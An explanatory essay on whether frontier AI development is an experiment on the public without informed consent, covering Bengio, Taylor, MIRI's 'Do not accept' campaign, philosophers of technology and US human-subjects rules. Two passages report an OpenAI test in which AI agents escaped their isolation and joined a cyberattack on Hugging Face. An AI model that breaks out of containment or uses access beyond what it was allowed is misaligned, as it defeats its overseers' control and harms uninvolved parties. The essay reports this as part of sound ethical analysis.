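# AI development as an experiment on humanity without informed consent

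## The charge and the argument behind it

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) say that the companies building the most capable systems are running an experiment on everyone alive, and that nobody agreed to take part. The charge combines two older ideas. The first is that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment, because people learn what it does to a society only by using it there. The second, from medicine, is that researchers may not experiment on people without their informed consent, which is permission a competent person gives freely after hearing and understanding what the researchers propose.

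Critics direct the charge at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A developer first trains a model by running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The developer then tests the model, and often uses it internally, before deploying it, which means making it available outside the company. Much of the charge concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Both users and non-users bear that risk, and a model can create some of it before deployment.

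Yoshua Bengio has put the charge bluntly. CBS News described him in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) as the most cited computer scientist of all time and one of three "godfathers" of AI. In a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026, he said "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment", and put the number of people running it at a dozen. The quotation comes from a single news report published four days later, Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. But Bengio had published much the same complaint in September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he objected that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions about AI, and said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

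Radar Digital reported that in Berlin Bengio compared AI with aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals. Firms in those industries must show independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. This is a complaint about who checks the product. A regulator that approves an aircraft does not ask for the consent of the passengers or the people under the flight path. In his UN speech, Bengio proposed licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a duty on developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. A government could impose all of these without asking any individual for permission. The guinea pig image therefore suggests a stricter standard than Bengio proposes.

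The campaign that first made the word "experiment" prominent used it more narrowly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, which EMSNow reprinted as *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, said that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request covered the training of larger models but not the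 systems already on the market. The "giant experiments" were therefore training runs, and their subjects were the models. In this sense of the word, the public is more like a bystander exposed to the risks of an experiment than a subject of it.

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, argues that digital companies constantly experiment on people without checks comparable to those in medicine. Her essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws the comparison with rules that bioethicists wrote after the abuses of twentieth-century medicine, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Software firms once treated a "beta" as a trial version that came before the finished product. Under what Taylor calls "continual beta", the trial never ends, and the firm watches its users in real time. Her examples include biometric and payment systems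 in refugee camps, and a programme in which mobile providers offered their African customers to firms that wanted to test financial and biometric applications. In another example, families received rent-free housing in return for living inside a permanent marketing experiment. Those families at least knew about the bargain, but a refugee who is told about a test may still be unable to decline a camp's payment system.

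Taylor also insists that the people who run the experiment are separate from the people who undergo it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a panel that "we" are conducting a massive historical experiment whose consequences may stay hidden for decades or centuries, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. The charge requires an experimenter other than the subject, because if humanity as a whole is the experimenter, the question of consent hardly arises, since nobody needs their own permission. Taylor rejects that "we" and writes that generative AI is an experiment "being conducted upon us". In Bengio's version, the dozen people are the separate experimenters.

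The most literal treatment of consent is a campaign that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, launched in November 2026. Its website, *Do not accept*, is written as terms of service. Under these terms, visitors accept that the companies' AIs are already escaping control, that the companies do not understand how their systems work, and that the companies keep breaking their safety commitments. They also accept that the technology "will very likely kill everyone" and that the companies cannot stop because someone else might build it first. News reports and quotations appear under the clauses, and the page ends with a form for declining. The parody partly fits, since clicking "accept" is how most people agree to anything a technology company does. But terms of service bind users, and the clause about killing everyone also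 concerns people who never clicked on anything.

*rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, quoted MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". It also faulted the campaign's film for not defining "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) or explaining why it would lead to extinction. Another forum member replied that many people respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the arguments. That may be true of advertising, but a viewer who signs because of the film alone is refusing the risks with about as little information as most people have when they accept them.

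### Three complaints under one slogan

These critics object to different things, and an answer to one complaint can leave the others standing.

Hidden testing is the complaint that companies wrong their users by trying things out on them without telling them. Taylor's continual beta is the clearest example. Telling users about the test and letting them decline looks like a fairly modest remedy. But declining may be harder than it seems, because developers are already building generative AI into the base layers of applications that, as Taylor says, people would find hard to avoid.

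One complaint is that AI companies are changing a society that never had a say. Taylor describes students who cheat on exams with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs with invented citations, and argues that such episodes weaken the shared standard people use to judge what is real. People who have never used a chatbot still depend on courts that must now check whether the cases in a brief exist, and disclosing more to users would not help them.

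Campaigners who make this complaint usually want the public to decide as a body. The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". On its petition page, the group seeks a million signatures to make it harder for "a few billionaires to decide humanity's future without us". The declaration calls for collective authorisation, which is permission given for a group by a vote, a representative body or a community process. Strong buy-in can exist even if a minority refuses, whereas individual consent lets a patient decline a trial regardless of what other patients want.

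Imposed risk is the complaint that developers expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without anyone's agreement. Bengio told the Security Council about three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. Misuse and loss of control fit this complaint, but concentration of power can cause harm without a catastrophe, so it fits at least as well under unasked change.

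Development alone can impose this kind of risk. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), Bengio and Charlotte Stix, a researcher in AI governance, warned that the companies' internal and often private development work is a serious threat to society. In 2026, according to the Reuters report that *Do not accept* summarises, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test set up their own message board, although they were meant to be sealed off from each other and from the internet. Some 700 of them then took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran their own code on the firm's machines. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it reached a company that had no part in the test, before any deployment, and no notice to users could have prevented that.

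Developers do not deny that such risks exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a preliminary prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 for its planned sale of shares. Radar Digital reports that in it the company acknowledged that sufficiently advanced systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks without adequate safeguards, and that its own safety measures might not prevent them all. These warnings describe what could happen, and companies tend to list risks liberally in a prospectus. The disclosure gives investors an informed choice about whether to buy shares, but people who never invest would face the same catastrophe and have no way to decline the risk.

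The critics disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. MIRI calls it very likely in its campaign, while Bengio told the Council that the future is "uncertain and debated" and based his case on the severity of the risks. The complaint about imposed risk does not require an agreed probability, because a person can object to any danger she never agreed to bear, so long as it is more than negligible. The size of the danger still affects how much her objection weighs against the benefits.

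One of these complaints can be resolved while others remain. A company that told its users about every test and let each of them opt out would end hidden testing but do nothing about imposed risk. If a parliament voted, after long debate, to bring AI into every school, the country would have been asked about that change, but a supplier might still be testing on pupils in secret, and people abroad would still have had no say about any danger that crosses the border.

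### The argument in five steps

Bengio, Taylor and MIRI make their case in speeches, an essay and a campaign, and none of them sets it out as a formal argument. Reconstructed from what they say, it runs:

1. Developing and deploying frontier AI is an experiment.
2. Everyone alive is a subject of that experiment.
3. An experiment on people is permissible only with the informed consent of its subjects.
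4. The subjects have not given informed consent, and perhaps could not give it.
5. So the experiment is impermissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "experiment" and "subject" keep the same meaning throughout, but most of the difficulty is in finding one sense of "experiment" that makes all the premises true. In a broad sense, which philosophers of technology have developed into a theory, an experiment is the introduction of any technology whose effects people can learn only by using it. This makes premise 1 easy to accept but premise 3 very hard to accept, because premise 3 would also have required everyone's consent to the railway and the smartphone. In the narrow sense used in human-subjects research, an experiment is a systematic investigation that intervenes on people, or uses data about them, to gain general knowledge. Decades of medical ethics then support premise 3,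 but premises 1 and 2 need proof, since a company may release a model mainly to sell it and may never study most of the people it affects.

The last words of premise 4 change what the argument supports. If people merely have not consented, developers could in principle ask them. But if people could not consent, either because developers cannot say what will happen or because eight billion people will never all agree, asking is pointless and the argument becomes a case for stopping.

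Each premise has its opponents, and rejecting one carries its own commitments.

The first premise is that frontier AI is an experiment. The alternative is to treat it as ordinary engineering, in which firms build, test and sell products, but this is difficult to defend because the builders can predict so little. MIRI's site *Do not accept* compares training to animal breeding, and quotes a 2020 paper in which Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture used in today's models, credited the success of some design choices to "divine benevolence". Shazeer was joking, but the paper offered no explanation of why the choices worked. Someone who rejects the word "experiment" still has to say what duties come with selling a product that its makers understand so poorly.

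**Premise 2.** A critic may accept that AI development is an experiment but deny that everyone is its subject. This is a natural reply to the 2023 letter, because the experiments it describes are training runs, which are experiments on a model. People downwind of a chemical plant, for example, are exposed to its accidents without being studied. The reply moves the dispute from research ethics to the ethics of imposing risk on others, but it does not show that the developers are acting rightly. Exposure without study can even be worse, since no one is watching for signs of harm.

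Opponents of premise 3 hold that consent is only one of several ways to make a risky project legitimate. Ethics committees waive consent for some research, and governments approve power stations and flight paths over the objections of people who live nearby. If everyone affected had to consent, one person could stop a project that affects millions, a difficulty known as the veto problem. Those who reject premise 3 still need to explain what can replace consent and whether frontier AI has it.

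The companies' most familiar defence is that pausing makes no sense if rivals keep racing ahead. *Do not accept* records that Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause development it could not make safe. The defence amounts to saying that an experiment without consent can be justified when someone more careless would otherwise run it. This disputes the word "only" in premise 3 but does not challenge premises 1, 2 and 4. Bengio answers that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies choose to run it. His reply is strongest against the developers as a group, because a single company can choose to stop but cannot make the others stop.

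**Premise 4.** The remaining option is to claim that people have agreed, either by signing up for the products or through elected governments that allow the work to continue. Signing up is agreement from users at best, and only to what the terms told them. Consent through governments covers more people, but it amounts to collective authorisation, so a defender who relies on it has also changed premise 3. It also leaves out everyone whose government has no authority over the companies.

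Several people who make the charge appear to stop short of step 5. The 2023 signatories asked for a six-month pause. Taylor asks regulators to widen the definition of experimentation and create ways to scrutinise and control it. Bengio proposes licences, which would be useless if no frontier system could qualify. All of them assume that frontier AI may go ahead under some conditions without the consent of everyone on Earth. Their demands fit a weaker version of premise 3, in which an experiment on people needs either their consent or an adequate substitute.

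## New technology as a social experiment

The broad sense of "experiment", in which premise 1 is easy to accept, is much older than frontier AI. Scholars used the word for events outside the laboratory long before they applied it to technology. In the early twentieth century, the Chicago sociologist Albion Small remarked that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have to study the ones that society arranges for them. The philosopher John Dewey called the introduction of a public policy a kind of experiment. In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger set out both parts of today's charge against AI companies: they described engineering as a form of social experimentation, and they proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such experiments are acceptable.

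In a 1994 article that described society as a laboratory, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments" and focused on how unpredictable the risks of new technologies are. In 2007 an expert group that included Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne returned to the position of the public in a report for the European Commission. They wrote that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state" and that public debate usually leaves this out. They added that serious ethical questions would follow if citizens were routinely taking part "in experiments which are not called by name". Taylor and Bengio now assert something close to this conditional claim about AI.

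Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, recounts this history in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He also defines what makes a technology experimental, which the earlier writers had left vague.

### What makes a technology experimental

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have used it too little to readily judge its social benefits and risks from experience. Simulations and laboratory tests help, but much of the uncertainty goes away only once the technology is in use.

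Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and display, was experimental by this definition because hardly anyone knew what it would be like to live among people who might be filming at any moment. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, since engineers have watched many such bridges carry traffic for years. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, because operators have run reactors for more than fifty years. But the waste has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years, and no one has experience of storing it for that long.

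The nuclear case shows that technologies can't be divided neatly into experimental and non-experimental. Whether a technology is experimental depends on which of its effects is considered and how long that effect takes to appear. Van de Poel concedes that the line is hard to draw, and even the bridge in his example stands on ground that has never carried one before. A university textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, treats many technological products as human experiments "to some degree".

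Frontier AI is experimental in most of the ways that worry its critics, but not all. Teachers now have several years' experience of students who use chatbots, so chatbots' effect on teaching is becoming less experimental, but nobody has experience of living alongside systems far more capable than people. Testing before release does not fully make up for this lack of experience. Joost Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on technology tests outside the laboratory, argues that developers can learn only so much about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from laboratory benchmarks and forecasts. The models' internal workings are opaque, and new behaviour may emerge that nobody designed.

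### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for experience to accumulate has its own drawback, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, its makers and the government can change it fairly easily, because businesses, laws and habits have not yet formed around it. But they do not yet know its effects, so they do not know what to change. By the time the effects become clear, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so any change is slow and expensive.

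One response is to get better at predicting a technology's effects. From 1972 to 1995, the United States formally assessed technologies before they were introduced, and several later programmes in Europe and America have tried to build foresight into research and design. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because it won't prevent all surprises and can focus attention on dramatic scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all matter on the planet. Drexler later agreed that this was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. The same criticism would apply to MIRI's campaign if extinction by AI were as unlikely as grey goo, but MIRI denies that it is.

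The other response is gradual introduction. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means trying a change in a limited part of society and learning from the mistakes before going further. The political scientist Charles Lindblom likewise thought that planners with limited knowledge do best to take small steps. Collingridge held a similar view, and traced several expensive technical failures to a lack of trial and error. When a technology is introduced gradually, its effects begin to show while few people depend on it, so its makers have some knowledge of those effects and still have some power to act on it.

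The European Union's experience with biofuels illustrates what can happen without such a period. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) summarises Lotte Asveld's study of the case. Policymakers first welcomed biofuels as a green technology, and many member states acquired an economic interest in them. When doubts arose about their effects, attempts to change the policy met fierce resistance. Asveld argues that a more experimental approach might have prevented this. Her claim is counterfactual, but the sequence she describes is the one Collingridge would have predicted.

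Gradual introduction works only if harms show up early, on a small scale, and in a form that people can survive and correct. Asbestos and the pesticide DDT, which Doorn and colleagues give as examples, caused harm that became apparent only after a long time. A slow start would have helped little unless it had lasted for decades. In AI, gradual introduction suits errors such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, which a developer can notice and fix. It suits catastrophic risk much less well, since nobody can learn by trial and error from a permanent loss of human control. Small-scale trials might still help if they reveal warning signs before a catastrophe.

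### Does the label change the question?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, doubts that the word "experiment" adds anything. In the title of a short 2013 reply to van de Poel, he declared that new technologies should not be treated as social experiments. Van de Poel answered in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), where he restated Peterson's objection that the proposal would replace the question "Is technology X ethically acceptable?" A chapter summary for Peterson's textbook, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press), gives the replacement as "Is technology X an ethically acceptable social experiment?" Because both questions contain the word "acceptable", it is fair to ask what the new wording adds.

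Peterson argued that the new question draws attention to how people talk about a technology, which has no bearing on whether the technology is acceptable. In their dispute over President Truman's use of the atomic bomb, van de Poel replied that the old question left out at least one clearly relevant consideration, which was whether there had been other ways to end the war. The example does not settle much, because someone who asks whether it was acceptable to use the bomb will want to know about the alternatives even without calling it an experiment.

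Van de Poel's 2015 article offers a better answer, although it does not present it as a reply to Peterson. Even if both questions are moral, they require different evidence. To answer the old question, a regulator needs to know a technology's risks and benefits, which are not yet known for an experimental technology. The new question depends partly on things she can check today, such as whether a company monitors the effects of its product, whether it is expanding in steps, and whether it could stop.

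But the new question cannot fully replace the old one. A company might introduce a useless and dangerous product slowly, with excellent monitoring, and that would still be unacceptable. Van de Poel addresses this by including a reasonable expectation of social benefit among the sixteen conditions in his framework. This condition brings back part of the old question but requires less foresight.

Peterson was not persuaded, and in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) he criticised possible motivations for adopting the idea. According to the milder textbook summary, the new question might be easier to answer, but nobody has formally tested the approach as an institution. Without such a test, the claim that regulators would decide better if they thought in terms of experiments is a reasonable guess.

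### How far the word can stretch

Other critics accept that the idea is useful but think its supporters apply it too broadly. If every novelty is an experiment, calling AI an experiment means only that it is new. Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *Policy experimentation*, describe an "experimentalist turn" across the social sciences over two decades, in fields as different as economics and architecture. Mollen counts them, along with the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, among those who warn that the concept may lose its analytical value.

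In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) defends a strict definition of an experiment as an intervention on an object of study, made to obtain an outcome that is at least partly predictable. Predictability here usually means that others could repeat the procedure and get the same result. The definition does not exclude technology, because Hansson thinks experiments began with people trying out different technical means to an end. It would cover a company that shows two versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen users and compares how long they stay, but not the arrival of chatbots in society, which nobody can repeat.

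Peter Kroes, another Delft philosopher, finds Hansson's standard too strict for technology in society and proposes a middle course in his chapter of *New Perspectives on Technology in Society* (2017). He counts an intervention with a practical goal as an experiment if the person making it also intends to learn from it how to reach that goal, and investigates it systematically. This excludes habitual actions and product launches that nobody studies.

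Under Kroes's test, releasing an AI model can be an experiment in some respects and not in others. A developer that studies how customers use its model, in order to improve the next one, is experimenting in that respect. But it is not experimenting on courts or schools if it never studies the model's effects on them. This result seems strange, because a company that takes less interest in its effects on others is less open to the charge of experimenting on them.

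Van de Poel avoids that result by separating two stages. Introducing a technology with unknown effects is already a "de facto" experiment, whatever its makers intend. They can then turn it into a deliberate and responsible one by monitoring what happens and learning from it. A company that learns nothing has failed to do something it should have done, and its indifference is no defence. As a result, "experiment" in the de facto sense means little more than "introduction under uncertainty". The definition excludes a bridge of a familiar kind, but it still includes a great deal that no ethics committee has ever reviewed.

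### An experiment that nobody controls

Kroes's more serious doubt is about control. Kroes (2015) explains in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that in the natural and social sciences, an experimenter stands outside the system she is studying. She decides what the system consists of, sets the conditions, and starts and stops the procedure. She does not control the result, since there would be no point in running an experiment whose result she could dictate. Experiments therefore normally have uncertain outcomes, but someone is in charge of the set-up.

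New technologies usually enter what Kroes calls socio-technical systems, which combine hardware with people and institutions. An electricity supply, for example, needs billing, insurance, laws and staff as well as power stations. The staff may go on strike, or ignore a protocol because they think it is wrong. Different groups disagree about what the system is for and try to redesign it from within, and nobody controls the whole system from outside. The system may also behave in ways that nobody can trace to its parts, as in the commonly cited example of blackouts.

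Experimenters cannot always stop an experiment once it has begun. Psychologists were able to end the Stanford prison experiment early, when its treatment of the volunteers became morally indefensible. But at Chernobyl, a test took an unexpected course that destroyed the operators' means of controlling it. Even when an experiment can be stopped, it may not be possible to restore what was there before, as when engineers load a beam until it buckles. Kroes sees no reason why an experiment with a new technology in society could not escape control as the Chernobyl test did. The OpenAI test in which agents went on to attack Hugging Face escaped control on a small scale.

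This complicates Bengio's picture of a dozen people experimenting on everyone else. The heads of AI companies respond to rivals, customers and governments, and they live in the society that their products are changing, so in Kroes's terms they are parts of the system. But their companies have far more control than any member of the public, though far less than a laboratory scientist. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines or decide not to train the next one, but it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

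AI development may better fit a looser kind of experiment. The political scientist Christopher Ansell describes "design experiments", in which practitioners keep revising an intervention while it is under way and nobody has full control. AI developers work in much the same way, updating their models while people use them. Kroes finds the idea interesting but doubts that these are really experiments, because if the thing under study keeps changing, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned, and about what. For example, if pupils' essays changed over a year of updates to a chatbot, their school would have trouble telling which version was responsible.

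Defenders of the experimental view draw the opposite lesson from the lack of control. Asveld says in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* that the word "experiment" suggests that people can stop, adjust or withdraw from a technology if the results are socially unacceptable. Jan Bergen, whose work on nuclear waste Doorn and colleagues summarise, considers experimentation responsible only if people can stop and undo the consequences. Kroes doubts that a project nobody can stop is an experiment, whereas Bergen would call it an irresponsible experiment. They could agree on every fact about frontier AI and still disagree about whether to use the word, because Kroes uses it to describe a procedure and Bergen uses it to set a standard.

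### From experiment to consent

Mollen calls the idea of technology as a social experiment "inherently normative". In his reading, its supporters think of a technology's introduction as an experiment and ask whether that experiment would be ethical. He distinguishes this from what he calls real-world research, in which someone explicitly sets out to learn something under everyday conditions, such as by testing self-driving cars on public roads. The two can overlap, but a technology may be a social experiment in van de Poel's sense without anyone doing research on the people it affects.

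Suppose a man wears Google Glass in a café soon after it comes out. The other customers are exposed to a technology whose social effects nobody knows, and they have reason to want its maker to watch for harm and correct it. Some may also object to his filming them, but that objection would apply equally to an ordinary camera. Now suppose the maker has paid him to go there and record how people react. The glasses are just as experimental as before, but the customers are now subjects of a study, and they can ask why nobody sought their permission.

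The difference matters because calling an activity research changes what people demand of it. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) gives the example of interviews, which require an ethics board's approval when a scientist conducts them but not when a journalist does. Hansson calls the problem of justifying such differences the boundary problem of research ethics. The boundary may be in the wrong place, but a critic who wants to move it must explain why the people on the other side deserve the same protection, and pointing out that a technology is new and unpredictable does not explain that.

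The uncertainty supports a duty to learn. People who expose others to effects they cannot predict should watch for those effects and be ready to change course when they find harm. Premise 1 of the charge, read in van de Poel's sense, is true of frontier AI, so its developers have that duty. The premise alone does not give each person a right to refuse, and van de Poel never says it does. He thinks individual informed consent is often unworkable for new technologies and asks instead for approval by democratically legitimate bodies. Kroes doubts that introducing a technology is an experiment in the usual sense, and also urges caution about applying informed consent to it.

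## Which AI activities are research on people

In the narrow sense of "experiment", the charge holds only if AI companies do research on people, and then only for the people they study. Ethics committees have decided for decades what counts as research and who counts as a subject. Writers on AI often start from the Common Rule, a US federal regulation published in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017.

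### The Common Rule's definitions

Section 102 of the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the particular people or organisation under study. The definition can cover testing and evaluation, but excludes journalism, criminal investigation and authorised national-security operations.

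A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information in the course of research, either by intervening on the person or by communicating with her. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes counts as an intervention, even if the study involves no medical procedure or questionnaire. A person the investigator never meets is also a subject if he uses private information, such as a medical record, from which he can readily identify her.

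The words "about whom" narrow the definition a good deal. If a scientist released a gas in a busy street and measured only how the gas spread, the passers-by would not be human subjects, however many of them breathed it in, because he would have learned nothing about them. (Other laws would presumably stop him.)

A study can fit both definitions and still not be covered, because the rule applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS's *45 CFR 46* lists fifteen such departments and agencies. The rule normally doesn't cover a study that a company pays for itself, but it would if a Pentagon contract paid for the study. Separate regulations cover trials of drugs and medical devices. When the rule applies, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the study, and the researchers normally need informed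 consent, though the board can waive it for some low-risk studies.

So the Common Rule does not normally bind a private AI developer that funds its own research. But the critics' complaint is moral rather than legal, so it matters more to them whether developers' activities fit the definitions.

### From the training run to everyday use

The 2023 open letter was about training runs. A training run can be research, since developers use smaller runs to learn how performance changes with size, and some of what they learn applies to other models. But they learn mostly about the model. People are involved because their words are in the training data, and because developers pay some of them to label data or rate the model's answers.

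In 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, a panel that advises HHS, considered the people whose data is used in AI research. Collecting medical records or social media posts for some other purpose is not research. When AI researchers later reuse the material, they can often claim an exemption because the posts are public or the names have been removed from the records. The committee expected that most of the remaining research would count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent. It concluded that much AI research complies with the Common Rule without necessarily protecting people well enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) suggests that policymakers may want to consider whether the protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private information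 to develop AI.

The paid workers are a harder case. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, argued for counting them as research participants, while the Association for Computational Linguistics treats annotators and human subjects as separate categories in its checklist for authors. McKee also found that, among papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 that had collected data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethics review and about 18% reported obtaining consent. Reporting both is standard in psychology. McKee used a language model to count these, and some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it.

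Even if the Common Rule applied to a training run, it would do little about catastrophic risk. The advisory committee pointed out that review boards may count a study's benefits to society at large, but only its risks to the subjects themselves. Most boards also understand the rule to exclude the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. A board could therefore approve the training of a dangerous model after confirming that the raters had signed consent forms.

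Tests before release mostly consist of a model answering questions or attempting tasks. Developers also hire people to attack the model and find its weaknesses. These testers deal with the investigators directly, but they are closer to colleagues than to subjects because the investigators record what the model did. People become subjects when a study measures their own behaviour. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) mentions one such study, in which 112 Harvard students were human subjects by any definition. It compared how well phishing emails written by people, by language models and by both together convinced the students.

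In a split test, also called an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The company has changed the users' surroundings to learn about their behaviour, so they seem to be human subjects if the test is research. Hospitals also have to work out whether they are doing research when they try to improve their care. According to guidance from HHS, a group of hospitals that introduces a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, and then checks whether errors have fallen, is not doing research. A hospital that introduces an untested treatment partly to collect evidence of how well it works may be doing research. Planning to publish the results does not settle whether a project is research. In *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health ask, among other things, whether the people running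 a project want knowledge that applies beyond their own institution.

By this standard, a developer that tries two answer lengths and keeps the one its users prefer is improving its product. If the same developer tests whether a flattering chatbot makes people more dependent, in order to learn about chatbots in general, it is doing research on people. The standard fits AI companies badly, because a finding that never leaves the company can still determine how a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people. It makes sense for a clinic, where a local finding concerns a few thousand patients.

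Ordinary use is at the other end of the range. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not taking part in an investigation, and she becomes a research subject only if the developer studies her conversations in a form that identifies her. People who never use the product are even further from being research subjects. A teacher who has to mark an essay written by a chatbot, or a worker who loses his job to one, is affected by the technology, but the company usually isn't collecting information about him. Like the passers-by in the street, most people are not research subjects under the Common Rule's definitions.

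### Iterative deployment

A staged release falls between a split test and ordinary use. The company releases a model partly to learn from what happens. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment and openly describes it as a way to learn.

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating each weaker system with more caution than it seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and because laboratory work cannot teach everything, OpenAI says "we must test systems in the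 real world".

Mollen gives independent reasons to believe that last claim. Benchmarks may cover only the abilities their designers already knew about, and a model that scores well may not perform well in a hospital or a school. No test of the model alone can measure a social effect such as lost jobs.

The best defence of iterative deployment is that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", as OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued. If a developer released nothing until it had built an extremely capable model, users, regulators and criminals would all first encounter the technology at its most dangerous, and nobody would have practice at handling its mistakes. If the developer releases weak models first, following Popper's piecemeal approach, some people will suffer from the mistakes, but the mistakes will be smaller and the developer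 can correct them.

How far the defence goes depends partly on whether lessons carry over from each model to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The defence also depends on the stakes still being low, which becomes less true as models improve. OpenAI foresees models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits, and says that it might then test in controlled settings or limit access to trusted users. It has already done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it released only to businesses at first, in September 2026, so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. At least in cybersecurity, the stakes no longer seem low. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the model was OpenAI's first to cross what the company calls the "critical" threshold for capability in that field.

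Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, disagree about where the policy of iterative deployment came from. In *Our principles*, Altman calls the concern over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but one that led the company to discover iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, he counts the policy among the company's best decisions and describes it as the industry standard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the same philosophy, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. If Brundage is right, the policy never required a company to release early, and it equally allows a company to hold a model back until it has absorbed the previous lesson.

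A staged release may count as research on people if the company uses it to study them. OpenAI says that it treats safety "as a science", that it measures and tests continuously, and that what it learns guides research on the next generation of safeguards. It also publishes some of this work for others to use. That is fairly close to a systematic investigation that aims at general knowledge. If the company records only how often the model fails, it is learning about the model, but if it wants to know how people misuse the model or come to rely on it, the critics have a good case for calling those people subjects. The case is weaker for Astra's first stage, which was at least partly a way to give defenders a head start.

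### Four cases

Whether someone counts as a human subject turns out to have little to do with how badly a test treats her.

Discussions of this question usually start with Facebook's study of emotional contagion. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left out some posts with positive words for one group and some posts with negative words for another, then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The effect was detectable but tiny, with people who saw fewer positive posts using about one fewer positive word per thousand.

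The users were human subjects by any reading of the definition, and they did not know about the study. Kramer and his co-authors treated the users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Mollen recounts that the Cornell University researchers consulted their review board, which decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern but also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Facebook announced a stricter internal review of its research later that year.

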